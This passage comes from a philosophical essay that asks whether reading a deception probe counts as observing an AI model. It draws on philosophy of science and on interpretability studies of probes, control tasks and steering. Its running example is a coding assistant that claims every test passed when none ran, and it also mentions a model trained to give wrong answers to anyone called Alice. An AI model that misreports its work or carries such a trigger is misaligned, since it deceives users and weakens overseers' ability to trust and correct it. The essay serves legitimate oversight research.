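Duede says that when a network's output is itself the finding, only transparency can currently justify it. Doboszewski and Elder disagree in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026). They discuss the Event Horizon Telescope, a group of radio telescopes around the world that together produce images of black holes. The telescopes collect such sparse data that many different images would fit, and algorithms have to fill in the gaps. The analysis is also slow. The team published images of the black hole M87* in 2019, 2024 and 2025 from data collected in 2017, 2018 and 2021. Machine learning could speed this up, but astronomers might then be unable to say why an algorithm produced one image rather than another.

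Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can trust such a method without understanding its inner workings if they meet certain conditions. The training data must cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and the astronomers must track any bias their choices introduce. They should also test the method in a domain they have already explored by other means. If they use it beyond such a domain, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

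In a search for asteroids in Hubble Space Telescope images, volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails, which researchers used to train a classifier. The classifier then flagged 2,487 possible new trails, and scientists confirmed 1,701 of them. Almost a third were left unconfirmed, but this did little harm because the scientists checked the results themselves and didn't need to know how the classifier worked.

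In another case opacity is a serious problem. Astronomers have compared complex simulations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, with eleven constraints drawn from observations. No model satisfies all eleven. Six seemed to at first, but each failed at least one when the astronomers ran the simulations for longer. The physics in the models may be incomplete, or the team may have measured or applied one of the constraints incorrectly, and they can't yet tell which. An imaging method trained on these simulations could inherit their faults. Similarly, a deception probe trained on synthetic examples could inherit faults from them if the people who wrote them had a mistaken idea of what a deceptive model is like.

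Judged by these conditions, the evidence for deception probes is mixed. Developers often train them on small sets of examples, which may cover little of the range of possible lies. They can test probes on lies they instruct a model to tell, but these are at best an explored domain, and lies it tells without being instructed to may fall outside that domain. Doboszewski and Elder describe a similar failure in cosmology, where a network estimated the density of matter in the universe to within 10% from a single simulated galaxy, but couldn't do so for galaxies from a different set of simulations. They also point out that mistakes in astronomy are unlikely to cause anyone serious harm, but an overseer can't always assume the same about mistakes with a probe.

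That leaves agreement with independent methods. Doboszewski and Elder would consider a claimed detection rather unreliable if it rested mainly on machine learning, with neither independent evidence nor an argument that the method is reliable. An overseer whose only evidence of deception is a probe's flag therefore needs either independent evidence or such an argument. A second probe trained on the same examples would add little because it would probably make many of the same mistakes. The record of which programs ran is independent of the probe, but it is evidence only of whether the assistant's statement was true.

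## Whether reading a probe counts as observing the model

A person who sees a dog in the garden can know that it is there without independent evidence or an argument that her eyes are reliable. An overseer whose only evidence of deception is a probe's flag seems to need one or the other. If reading a probe counts as observing the model, she might need neither. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether scientists observe things with instruments. They mostly had microscopes in mind, and a probe resembles a microscope only in some ways.

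### Van Fraassen on instruments

Bas van Fraassen denies that using an instrument is observing. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he defends constructive empiricism, the view that science aims at *empirically adequate* theories. A theory is empirically adequate, roughly, if what it says about observable things is true. A scientist can accept a theory without believing what it says about unobservable things. Scientific realists hold that science aims at theories that are true about unobservable things too.

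Van Fraassen uses "observation" to mean perception with the unaided senses. *Empiricism for cyborgs* (Toon 2014) explains that the moons of Jupiter are observable on this view, even though we need a telescope to see them from Earth, because we could see them without one if we were close enough. But nobody can get close enough to a microbe to see it with the naked eye, so microbes are unobservable however good our microscopes become.

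Van Fraassen accepts that people see something when they look into a microscope, but he thinks the microscope has created a new appearance, as sun and rain create a rainbow. Several people can point at a rainbow and photograph it, though there is no coloured arch in the sky. He calls such appearances public hallucinations. Votsis (2025), in *Grounded empiricism*, describes how he distinguishes them from private images, such as dreams, and from images that are themselves objects, such as paintings. Some public hallucinations copy real things, and we can check that a reflection in a lake copies a tree by looking at the tree. We can't see a microbe without an instrument, so van Fraassen recommends suspending judgement about what, if anything, the microscope's image copies.

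This advice would have helped biologists studying mesosomes, structures that appeared in electron microscope images of bacteria. They took about two decades to establish that their method of preparing the samples had created the structures. Votsis says researchers discovered this when they fixed the samples by freezing instead of with chemicals. Interpretability has had similar trouble. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which popular methods for visualising a network's workings produced compelling pictures that had little to do with its computation.

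If van Fraassen is right, a probe's score is a new appearance. A good theory of the model and the probe should account for the score, but an engineer who reads it can suspend judgement about whether it reveals a state inside the model.

### Three realist replies

In 1962, Grover Maxwell asked where observation is supposed to stop. We can look through a windowpane, then glasses, binoculars, a weak microscope and a strong one. Each step is small, and it would be arbitrary to say that we see things up to one step and only appearances after it. Van Fraassen accepts that "observable" is vague, but most useful words are vague and still have clear cases. Some men are plainly bald, even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald.

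Ian Hacking focused on what people do with microscopes. Microscopists use tiny metal grids to keep track of where things are in a sample. A draftsman draws a large grid with a letter in each square, and technicians shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. Almost any microscope shows the same grid with the same letters. Hacking thinks no one can seriously doubt that the image is accurate, because people made the grid to be that way. Votsis adds a case of intervention, in which someone watches through a microscope while guiding a needle into an egg to fertilise it.

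Hacking also points out that microscopes relying on different physical processes often show the same structures in a cell. It would be a preposterous coincidence, he says, if each process happened to produce the same illusion. As Toon notes, this seems to be an inference to the best explanation, and van Fraassen rejects that kind of inference altogether. Votsis tries to reach the same conclusion by elimination. He argues that the agreement must come from the instruments, their calibration, the preparation of the samples or the samples themselves, and that the first three can't account for it. An empiricist could still ask how he knows the list is complete.

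Humphreys argues in *Extending Ourselves* (2004) that instruments enlarge our natural abilities in two ways. In *extrapolation*, an instrument extends the range of a property we can already observe. A ruler can measure an object's size to about half a millimetre, and an optical microscope to about a thousandth of a millimetre. In *augmentation*, an instrument gives us access to a property we couldn't observe at all, such as the spin of an electron. Dellsén, in *Expanding the Empirical Realm*, thinks it very implausible to deny that extrapolation is observation, since a person who puts on glasses still observes the street, not her lenses. He finds it less implausible to say that physicists who "observe" spin really observe the readings on their equipment.

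A deception probe would have to be a case of augmentation, because nobody has an unaided view of a model's intentions for the probe to sharpen.

### Toon's extended perception argument

Realists often call instruments extensions of the senses. Toon asks whether this might be literally true, using the *extended mind thesis*, the claim that things outside the body can be part of a person's cognitive processes. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued for it in 1998 with the story of Otto and Inga. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address in it and sets off too. Clark and Chalmers say that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and conclude that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even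 before he opened the notebook.

Their argument relies on the *parity principle*. If something outside the head works in a way that we would readily count as cognitive had it happened inside the head, then it is part of the person's cognitive process. Toon applies this to an instrument Y that detects an object X:

1. X is detectable with Y but not with the unaided senses.
2. When the scientist uses Y, it forms part of her perceptual processes, because
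   - if Y were inside a Martian's head, we would count it as part of the Martian's perceptual processes, and
   - by the parity principle, we should then count it as part of the scientist's.
3. So X is observable.

If we met a Martian with the equivalent of an eye and a light microscope in its head, we would readily say that it could perceive microbes. A scientist using a light microscope has the same equipment, except that the microscope is outside the head, which suggests that the scientist can perceive microbes too.

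Maxwell had already imagined a mutant who could see X-rays, and van Fraassen had answered that "observable" means observable to us, not to mutants. Toon avoids this answer by arguing that some of us already have extended senses. The argument doesn't rely on inference to the best explanation or on how using a microscope feels.

One objection is that Otto always has his notebook with him and trusts it automatically, whereas a scientist leaves her microscope in the laboratory and sometimes suspects that it is broken. Toon answers by imagining a Martian with a microscope inside him, which works only when he is well rested and which he doesn't always trust. We would still say that he perceives microbes when it works. Such a microscope may be enough for perception, but Clark himself sees a problem for knowledge, because the less a user notices a tool, the less likely she is to check it.

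### Looking through an instrument and looking at its output

A critic replied to Toon in 2022 that his argument fails for most scientific instruments, even if the extended mind thesis is true. The argument may work for optical microscopes. The simplest are single glass beads, and a Martian with one in its head would just have unusually small eye lenses, as some fish do. The light that reaches the eye has passed through the microbe or bounced off it, and the glass contains no picture of the microbe to inspect.

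An atomic force microscope, by contrast, drags a tip only a few atoms wide across a sample. Bumps in the surface push the tip up and down, a laser beam registers the movement, and a computer turns the measurements into an image. The user sees the surface only by looking at another object, the image on the screen. The computer could have converted the same measurements into sounds instead.

The critic thinks the case of a Martian with an atomic force microscope in its head seems to support Toon only because we picture the Martian looking around and sensing the shapes of tiny things. A real atomic force microscope needs a carefully prepared sample, protection from vibration and sometimes hours for the temperature to settle, and it produces an image that somebody has to interpret. A better comparison is a Martian with a camera in its head that stores photographs for it to look through later.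 If the Martian consulted them to answer questions about a crime, we would say it was remembering the crime, not seeing it again. On the critic's view, we observe whatever we can detect with our senses without producing a new material object to look at. This puts the limit of observation near where van Fraassen drew it.

### Can the limits of observation move?

Constructive empiricists can draw the line between observable and unobservable in more than one place. Dellsén (2024) says that a constructive empiricist could even count microbes as observable, provided that microscopes are reliable and widely available. He thinks this flexibility creates a problem. Suppose a theory of electromagnetism is right about everything observable today but wrong about magnetic fields. If somebody invents an instrument that lets us perceive magnetic fields, the theory becomes empirically inadequate. So a scientist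 who wants empirically adequate theories seems to have a reason not to extend her powers of observation, which is absurd. Scientists extend them whenever they can, apparently without worrying about this.

Gava (2024), in *Expanding the Empirical Realm*, a reply with the same main title, answers that nobody ever knows that a theory is empirically adequate, so scientists never have a known success to protect and always have reason to keep testing. Gava also points out that the outputs of instruments are already among the observable things a theory has to fit. If a theory of how hornets fly is wrong about the fine structure of their wings, a realist and van Fraassen will both count the microscope's image against it, the realist because the image reveals the structure and van Fraassen because the theory failed to predict the image.

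This seems a good answer to Dellsén, and it makes the dispute about probes somewhat less important. If a developer believes that her model never deceives anyone, and a probe starts flagging its replies, she has to explain the flags whether or not she calls them observations. She could suggest that the probe responds to the vocabulary of software testing, in which case honest conversations about tests should also score high. An empiricist can check this without taking any view about hidden states.

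But some explanations might match on every score, activation and reply, and differ only on whether the model intended to mislead. Van Fraassen would advise suspending judgement about which is true. Smith and colleagues, who doubted that questions about a model's goals always have a determinate answer, might add that there may be no fact about which is true.

### A probe in the Martian's head

Suppose the Martian has the probe built into him. He might listen in on a model's activations and simply sense that something is wrong when it deceives someone, like the dinner guest who sensed that her host was racist. Many of us would say that he perceives the deception. Or he might find the number 0.75 in his mind and have to work out what it means, what the threshold is, and whether the developers trained his probe on lies like this one. This second Martian is much closer to an actual overseer, and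 he seems to read something and draw a conclusion from it.

So the critic's reply applies to probes, and if anything it is stronger for them. An atomic force image resembles the surface it depicts, but a score of 0.75 doesn't resemble anything, so someone has to tell the overseer that high scores mean deception rather than honesty. If the developers had reversed their labels, the same response from the model would have scored about 0.25.

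A designer might try to make reading a probe feel more like seeing, for instance by turning suspicious sentences red. After a few months, an overseer might stop thinking about scores and feel that she was seeing the lies themselves. A microscopist may likewise feel that she is seeing the microbe itself, but according to Gava, van Fraassen thinks this feeling would disappear if someone connected the microscope to a projector and showed her the image on a wall. The overseer's feeling would similarly weaken if the designer showed her the scores behind the red sentences.

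Toon's first premise, that the instrument detects the object, is a more serious obstacle. Nobody in the debate disputes it for microscopes and microbes, but whether a deception probe detects deception is exactly what the overseer wants to know. If the probe responds to vocabulary, a Martian with the probe in his head perceives vocabulary, and the parity principle doesn't imply that anyone perceives deception.

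Votsis offers a way to test the premise. He suggests that our eyes and ears deserve trust because, in suitable conditions, they respond similarly to similar things and differently to different things, and because their output helps us predict the world and act in it successfully. Any instrument that does the same should count as a means of observation, whatever it is made of. By this standard, a probe that catches one kind of lie and misses another, like the one Moustafa and colleagues tested, is a poor detector of lies in general, though it may still be a decent detector of the kind it catches.

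Votsis also counts something as observable for everyone in a community if the community has a detector for it. Few people can use the James Webb Space Telescope, but on his view what it registers is observable for all of us. He would allow artificial agents to be members of such a community, so if a program ran a sufficiently good probe, deception would be observable for the overseer even if she never saw a score. But "observable" here means only that her community has a way to detect deception. She may not have observed it herself, only read about it in a report.

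### The activations are already in view

Researchers can see a model's activations without a probe, though so far we have treated the probe as a device for revealing something too small or too faint to see. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can observe a network exactly and intervene on it at any point with arbitrary precision. They compare this to a physicist who could see subatomic particles with the naked eye and move each atom at will.

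In the toy case, an engineer can print the activations, (1.5, 0.4, 0.9). Unlike a photograph of a microbe, a copy of this list is the same thing as the original. She also doesn't have to freeze a sample or worry about vibration, as she might with a microscope. She can change the third entry to 0.6, run the rest of the model and see the output. Reruns may differ slightly, but she can copy the recorded activations as often as she likes without losing anything.

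An overseer could follow a series like Maxwell's, starting with the line in the weekly report and moving to the flag, the score, and finally the activations. Each step removes something between her and the model, until she is looking at the numbers the model was computing with. She still can't see whether it was deceiving the user. In Maxwell's series, stronger lenses bring the microbe into view, but a more precise copy of the activations would only give her more decimal places.

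The engineer hasn't observed what the numbers stand for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the variables that matter in a network's computation, which researchers call features, are generally not its individual neurons or weights. Researchers have to posit features and look for evidence of them, as physicists did with subatomic particles. The atomic force microscope is therefore an imperfect comparison. Its users rely on an image because they can't see the surface any other way, whereas the engineer can look directly at the activations used to compute the score but still not know what they mean.

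Interpretability researchers' use of the word "observational" can obscure the difference between reading a probe and observing the state it is named after. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) contrasts information that is observable from activations with information that the model causally uses, and treats probes as a way of finding the first kind. "Observable" here means only that someone can read the information off the activations without intervening on the model.

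Hacking's arguments don't close the gap either. He trusted microscopes partly because people can act on what they see, and engineers can alter activations far more freely than anyone can alter a cell. Such interventions can show that a number affects the model's output, but not what the number means. Developers also lack a good equivalent of the metal grid, where the draftsman knew which letters he had drawn. They could build a model with a known property and check whether the probe finds it, as they might with the model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. But in that case they know only that they produced wrong answers, not whether they produced an intention to deceive.

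Agreement between instruments is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Hu and colleagues discuss sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a larger set of features, few of them active at once. When researchers train several autoencoders separately, the individual features may differ between them, while the broader regions of activation space they occupy stay much the same. This agreement is some evidence that the regions are not an accident of one training run. It gives less support to the individual features, which are what people usually want to name.

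### Knowing that a tank is empty by looking at a gauge

A driver who glances at her fuel gauge can see that her tank is empty without seeing the tank. A baby who looks at the same gauge sees it but doesn't see that the tank is empty. The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished seeing a thing from seeing that something is the case. *Observation and growth in scientific knowledge* calls these non-epistemic and epistemic seeing, and extends the account to scientific observation.

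The baby lacks what Dretske called a *connecting belief*, a belief that links the reading to the tank. In his example, two people look at the same bathroom scale, but only the one who knows how its readings relate to weight sees that she weighs sixty kilos.

To have a good connecting belief, a person needs to know what the reading means. Dretske, in a passage that MIT OpenCourseWare quotes, says it means whatever the instrument would be reacting to if it were working properly. If a gauge's needle moves to a certain position at 10 psi when the gauge works properly, then the needle in that position represents the pressure as 10 psi, even if the gauge is broken and the pressure is really 14 psi.

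An overseer could learn about deception in the same way, by reading a score or even a flag. She would need to believe, correctly and with good reason, that the flag belongs to this conversation, that the software is working, and that the probe would probably not have flagged the reply if the assistant had been honest. The first two beliefs were false in the earlier example where the monitoring software froze, and the third was false when the probe responded to vocabulary.

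"Working properly" is also harder to define for a probe than for a gauge. An engineer designs a gauge to respond to pressure and can explain how pressure moves the needle, whereas a training algorithm shapes a probe to separate two sets of examples. A probe that learned to detect software from the lopsided examples described earlier has done what its training rewarded. We can call it faulty because its developers wanted a deception detector, but it may have no broken part.

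Dretske's definition of information shows how much depends on background knowledge. Let r be a signal, such as a reading, and k what its recipient already knows. According to Votsis, Dretske holds that r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

To give someone the information that s is F, a signal must make it certain, given what she already knows, that s is F, and her knowledge alone must not have made it certain. If a driver knows that her fuel gauge sticks at "empty" one time in five, the needle doesn't give her the information that the tank is empty. A needle in the same position could give that information to a driver whose gauge works properly.

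Few flags would meet this condition. Suppose the overseer starts out thinking that one reply in fifty is deceptive, and a flag raises the probability to one in five. By Dretske's definition, the flag doesn't carry the information that the assistant deceived the user. Votsis thinks requiring certainty is too strict and proposes, among other changes, that an observation need only raise the probability. By that standard, the flag does carry information. A one-in-five chance of deception gives the overseer a reason to read the conversation, but it is far too low for the overseer to know what happened in it.

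### Does knowledge require observation?

The traditional definition of knowledge doesn't mention observation. Internalists look at the overseer's reasons, including those for her connecting belief, while externalists look at how the score is connected to the model's state. For both, it matters little whether she observed a deception or inferred it from a number. Dretske wanted more than a reliable process. In a remark quoted in other notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he asks for grounds that carry information about whatever the belief concerns. Perceptual experience supplies such grounds when we know something by perception, but a line in a log could also supply them if it were closely enough tied to the facts.

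Observation matters more to Michael Ayers, who distinguishes primary from secondary knowledge. Primary knowledge comes from being directly aware of something, as when we see a cup and can tell that we know about it by seeing it. According to *Knowing perspicuously knowing how one knows* (2021), Ayers thinks a person can have secondary knowledge without being in a position to know how she knows, but nobody could have it without some primary knowledge. The overseer's knowledge of a deception would be secondary at best, resting on primary knowledge of things like the words on her screen. How she knows about the deception would be less clear to her than how she knows what is on the screen, but she could still know about it.

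An overseer could accept van Fraassen's constructive empiricism about physics and still claim to know that a model deceived someone, if Dellsén is right that the view entails nothing about what people can know. Dellsén says it is a view about the aim of science and about what accepting a theory involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* also treats it as an interpretation of science, which succeeds if it makes scientific practice intelligible. Toon, by contrast, describes constructive empiricists as limiting scientific knowledge to what the unaided senses can reach.

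She would have to give up the claim only if she also held that we should believe nothing about what we can't observe. On that view she could still believe that the probe scored 0.75, that the assistant wrote that every test had passed, and that the record shows no test was run. She could also treat the model as deceptive when deciding whether to deploy it, much as a scientist can work with a theory without believing all of it. But she could not write in her report, as something she believes, that the model meant to mislead the user.

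## What a probe score is evidence of

An overseer who is willing to believe in states she can't observe still needs evidence for them. In the toy case, she has a score of 0.75 and wants to conclude that the coding assistant deceived its user. She first has to establish the decodability claim and then the use claim, and each step toward that conclusion needs evidence that the previous step doesn't supply.

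### Has the probe found the property or learned the examples?

A probe may do well on labelled examples because of what the activations encode or because of what the probe learned in training, since a flexible enough probe can memorise which label goes with which input. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this memorisation in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), when researchers mostly probed for grammar. Suppose a probe labels "walk" as a verb. According to *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), it could have learned only to match the word to the label, without using anything the model encodes about the word's role in the sentence.

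To find out, researchers build a *control task*. They give each word in the vocabulary a random label, and then relabel the whole dataset to match, so that "walk" might count as an adjective wherever it appears. Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe itself could learn such arbitrary labels. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

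A deception probe that gets 95% of the real labels right and 60% of the random ones has a selectivity of 35 points. If it got 93% of the random ones right, its selectivity would be 2 points, and Barez and colleagues would say we can't tell whether it has found deception or exploited something irrelevant. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy at labelling parts of speech, which counts in favour of simple probes like the one in the toy case.

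Control tasks have critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one label in a control task. The best strategy for a control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it an odd comparison for grammar. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that looked highly selective on other tests but scored 74.48% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective method in the comparison. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't help predict random labels. Activations probably can help, because the labels are assigned to words and activations usually reveal which word the model is reading. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how compactly one could send the labels to someone who already has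 the activations.

Researchers still use control tasks, but they can now design them to test a particular suspicion. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers patch it in elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states from the same position. They compared the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. All 50 probes at the main layers beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

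The same idea would expose the deception probe whose developers took every deceptive example from software and every honest one from cooking, if they shuffled the labels within each topic. All the labels within a topic are the same, so shuffling would change nothing. The control probe would do exactly as well as the real one, and the selectivity would be zero. An ordinary control task wouldn't catch the problem, because the probe hasn't memorised anything and the topic really is in the activations.

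### Does the probe add anything to the model's answer?

Even a selective probe may give the overseer no information beyond what she could get from the model's output. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied a probe that seemed to reveal a great deal. They gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and a single change, such as a negation, made the other half invalid. The model answered YES every time, but a linear probe on one of its layers separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, on types of argument that the researchers had kept out of the probe's training data.

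The model's output logits contained much of the information it seemed to be withholding. A logit is a number that a model computes for every token it could write next, and the model favours tokens with high logits. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the logit for NO from the logit for YES. If this margin is 5 for a valid conclusion and 4 for an invalid one, the model answers YES to both because both margins are above zero, but the valid conclusion still has the larger margin. The results followed roughly this pattern, and the margin alone separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. Moving the cut-off from zero to a single fitted value raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81.0%, and showing it four worked examples had almost the same effect.

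In larger models, the logits held nearly everything that the probe found:

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when choosing between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the model's own margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's small remaining advantage was real. On the 82 questions that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong, the probe was right 63.4% of the time. But most of the apparent hidden knowledge in the smallest model was the result of a badly placed threshold. The model already said YES almost every time before the stage of training that rewards agreeable answers, so it did not learn to do so from that stage.

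The probe was also detecting something besides logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, leaving nothing for the conclusion to follow from, a probe still reached 0.817, apparently because some of the altered conclusions sounded implausible. They therefore built a second task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model has to verify the ant's final position, since wrong coordinates look just like right ones. On short paths the probe reached 0.704 and the margin 0.587. On longer paths, which the model couldn't follow, neither detected much. In a third setting, where models wrote their own conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did.

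A deception probe should be tested against the same comparisons. If a program given only the assistant's reply can identify deceptive replies as well as the probe does, a score of 0.75 gives the overseer no reason to believe in anything hidden. The results may not carry over directly, because they come from small models judging logic puzzles in English. Lies could also be harder to detect from logits. An assistant about to write "all tests passed" would presumably give those words high logits whether it was lying or mistaken, so the probe might add more.

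### Changing the board inside an Othello model

None of this shows that the model uses what the probe decodes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain this gap using Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The bottom rung covers associations, such as high probe scores going with deceptive replies. The middle rung covers the effects of interventions, such as a change in the activations making the assistant more honest on average. The top rung covers counterfactuals about a single case, such as the claim that this assistant would have admitted to skipping the tests if its third activation had been lower. A probe score belongs on the bottom rung, and evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one.

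A well-known series of experiments on the board game Othello reached the middle rung. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes how Li and colleagues trained a language model in 2023 on millions of Othello games, each given only as a list of moves, such as A4, E6, B3, with no board and no rules. At its best, the model made legal moves 99.99% of the time. It did almost as well after the researchers retrained it without a quarter of the game tree and tested it on ordinary games, so it can't have been simply repeating sequences it had seen.

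A probe's failure is poor evidence that a model lacks the information, as Yetman points out. Li's team probed a model trained on Othello games for whether each square was black, white or empty, and succeeded only with non-linear probes. If they had tried only linear ones, they might have concluded that the model had no record of the board. Nanda and colleagues later trained a linear probe that successfully classified each square as empty, "mine" (held by the player about to move) or "yours".

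Next, Nanda and colleagues changed the activations but not the list of moves. At each layer, they added a vector that flipped one square from "yours" to "mine", or the reverse. In Othello, a move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, so changing who owns one disc can make a legal move illegal. After the intervention, the model's predicted moves fitted the altered board instead of the one the players had reached.

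This is much better evidence of use than a change in behaviour alone. Almost any disturbance to the activations might alter the predicted moves, but an arbitrary one is unlikely to produce moves that fit one particular imaginary board. Still, the model doesn't use the board at every stage. Late in a game, when nearly every empty square is a legal move, it often computes its next move before it computes the board.

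Engineers could try something similar on the coding assistant by shifting its activations away from the deceptive side of the probe. But they would have no standard for its output as exact as the rules of Othello, which determine which moves should become legal. An assistant that stopped deceiving might admit that it ran no tests, offer to run them, or change the subject.

Interventions on language models are also hard to interpret. If the output doesn't change, the model may have a second route to it. If the output does change, the cause may still be unclear. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that altering a feature often affects several behaviours at once, has different effects on similar inputs, and can't be distinguished from altering some other feature. For the first of these three problems, Yetman recommends Harding's precaution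 of checking that probes for other properties still produce the same results after the intervention.

Researchers often describe their results in language that suits a higher rung. Joshi and colleagues audited 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged 53.5% to be worded more strongly than the method allowed, or 47.0% on a more cautious count. In about an eighth of the claims, the gap was two rungs, typically where a probe had decoded something and the paper said that the model "encodes" it. Joshi and colleagues say that their figures don't show the findings to be untrustworthy. The audit is also limited because language models annotated the claims and agreed with one another only moderately. In addition, it treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, while many researchers may only mean that they can decode the property. An overseer can't tell from the word "encodes" in a summary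 which meaning the researcher intended.

### Six measurements that went wrong

Some misleading results come from the instruments themselves. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six failures from a research programme on refusal and moral judgement in four open-weight models. Each produced a plausible number rather than an error message.

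- **The control scored below chance.** One instrument measured how far a direction in activation space lay among the directions associated with moral content. At the token where OLMo-3 decides whether to refuse, the moral directions themselves scored between 0.40 and 0.47, while random directions could reach 0.557. A low score for refusal would have seemed to show that refusal had nothing to do with morality, but the instrument couldn't have found a connection there.
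- **An outlier was somewhere else.** A single activation entry accounted for 32% of the variance in Llama-3.1, which cast doubt on every measurement of the model. The outlier turned out to affect the text of the request but not the token where the model makes its decision.
- **The random baseline was useless.** In Qwen2.5, one entry accounted for 59% of the variance. Random directions drawn to match the model's activations nearly all lined up with it and scored so high that no real direction could stand out. Rescaling the entries largely fixed this.
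- **The parts added up to too much.** When researchers divided an effect among OLMo-3's components, the contributions came to 3.05 times the true total because the calculation had skipped a normalisation step. The standard check let this through, since it rejected only totals that were too low.
- **The model had no room to move.** GPT-OSS kept refusing seven harmful requests after researchers inserted reasoning that made the requests look innocent, so its refusals seemed irreversible. But it had been refusing these requests so firmly that a partial effect wouldn't have shown. When the researchers tried a graded series, the strongest version got it to comply with six requests out of ten.
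- **The measurement came too late.** At layer 16, Llama seemed much harder than OLMo to turn from refusing to complying. By that layer, Llama had already made its decision. At layer 12, the difference between the models on the same measure fell from 1.03 to 0.26.

If an overseer's probe gives low scores even to known lies, a low score on a new reply isn't evidence of honesty. And if the probe reads a layer where the model's wording is already determined, its score may reflect that wording rather than whatever led the model to produce it.

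Reblitz-Richardson also retested an earlier result in which pushing Llama's activations along a "harmfulness" direction seemed to reverse 23% of its decisions to comply or refuse. In the new test, the push reversed none, while random pushes of the same size reversed many of the close decisions. All this evidence comes from one research programme, and each of the six failures appeared in only one or two models, so we can't infer from it how common such failures are.

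### What it takes to represent something

Suppose the engineers avoid these mistakes and show that the assistant uses the information their probe decodes. To reach the state claim, they need an account of what it is for a model to be in a state *about* something. Yetman offers one. A system S has an internal state R that represents a feature z if

- *information*: R carries information about z;
- *exploitability*: S can exploit that information;
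- *behaviour*: exploiting it enables S to behave robustly in ways related to z;
- *role*: R plays a causal part in the mechanisms behind that behaviour.

Yetman claims that these conditions are jointly sufficient, and leaves open whether all of them are necessary. "Information" here means mutual information, which is how much the uncertainty about one variable falls when we learn another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

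H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Let X be whether a reply is deceptive and Y be whether a probe flags it. If half of all replies are deceptive, H(X) is one bit. Suppose the probe flags half of the replies, and 90% of the flagged replies and 10% of the others are deceptive. Then H(X|Y) is about 0.47 bits, so the flag carries about 0.53 bits of information about deception. It is easy for a probe to carry some information about deception. Even a detector of software vocabulary does so if deceptive replies use that vocabulary more often than honest ones.

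The other conditions are harder to meet. Yetman compares a representation to a map of Toronto, which also carries information about the ink available at the printer's. The map doesn't represent the ink, because nobody uses it for anything involving ink. For a language model, a successful linear probe is evidence of the first two conditions, because the rest of the network could compute anything such a simple probe can. Testing the last two requires interventions like the one on the Othello model. Yetman thinks that model meets all four.

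The model that gives wrong answers to anyone called Alice might also meet Yetman's conditions, but it would be representing that it is talking to Alice, not that it is misleading her. Yetman's account covers only states that are supposed to fit the world, as beliefs do. Deception requires an intention, which is supposed to make the world fit it, so the account isn't meant to settle whether the model has one.

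Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four further standards for saying that a language model has beliefs. Its representations of truth should be reasonably accurate, coherent with one another, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use them as beliefs are used. Their earlier experiment shows why coherence matters. They trained probes on a LLaMA model to tell true statements from false ones, with accuracies between 72.2% and 97.3%. When they tested the probes on negated versions of the same statements, accuracy dropped sharply, in some cases to below chance. A probe that classifies both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true isn't tracking what the model believes.

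In his 2025 paper on propositional interpretability, David Chalmers sets the more ambitious goal of describing AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. The assistant might believe the proposition that the tests passed, doubt it, or want the user to believe it. Chalmers imagines a "thought log" that records a system's attitudes over time. From such a log, the overseer could learn that the assistant believed no tests had run and wanted the user to believe that they had passed. The toy probe gives her only a number, so she has to take both the attitude and the proposition from the probe's name.

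### Where do the labels come from?

Developers validate a probe by comparing its scores with labels. In Othello, the labels are beyond dispute, because anyone can replay the moves and see who holds each square. The labels in the logic experiment are almost as secure. But the label "deceptive" is supposed to describe the model's own state, and the developers have no independent reading of that state. This suggests an argument that they can never validate a deception probe:

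1. To validate the probe, developers need examples in which they already know whether the model was deceiving someone.
2. They can find this out only from the model's instructions, its output, its reports about itself, or another instrument that reads its internals.
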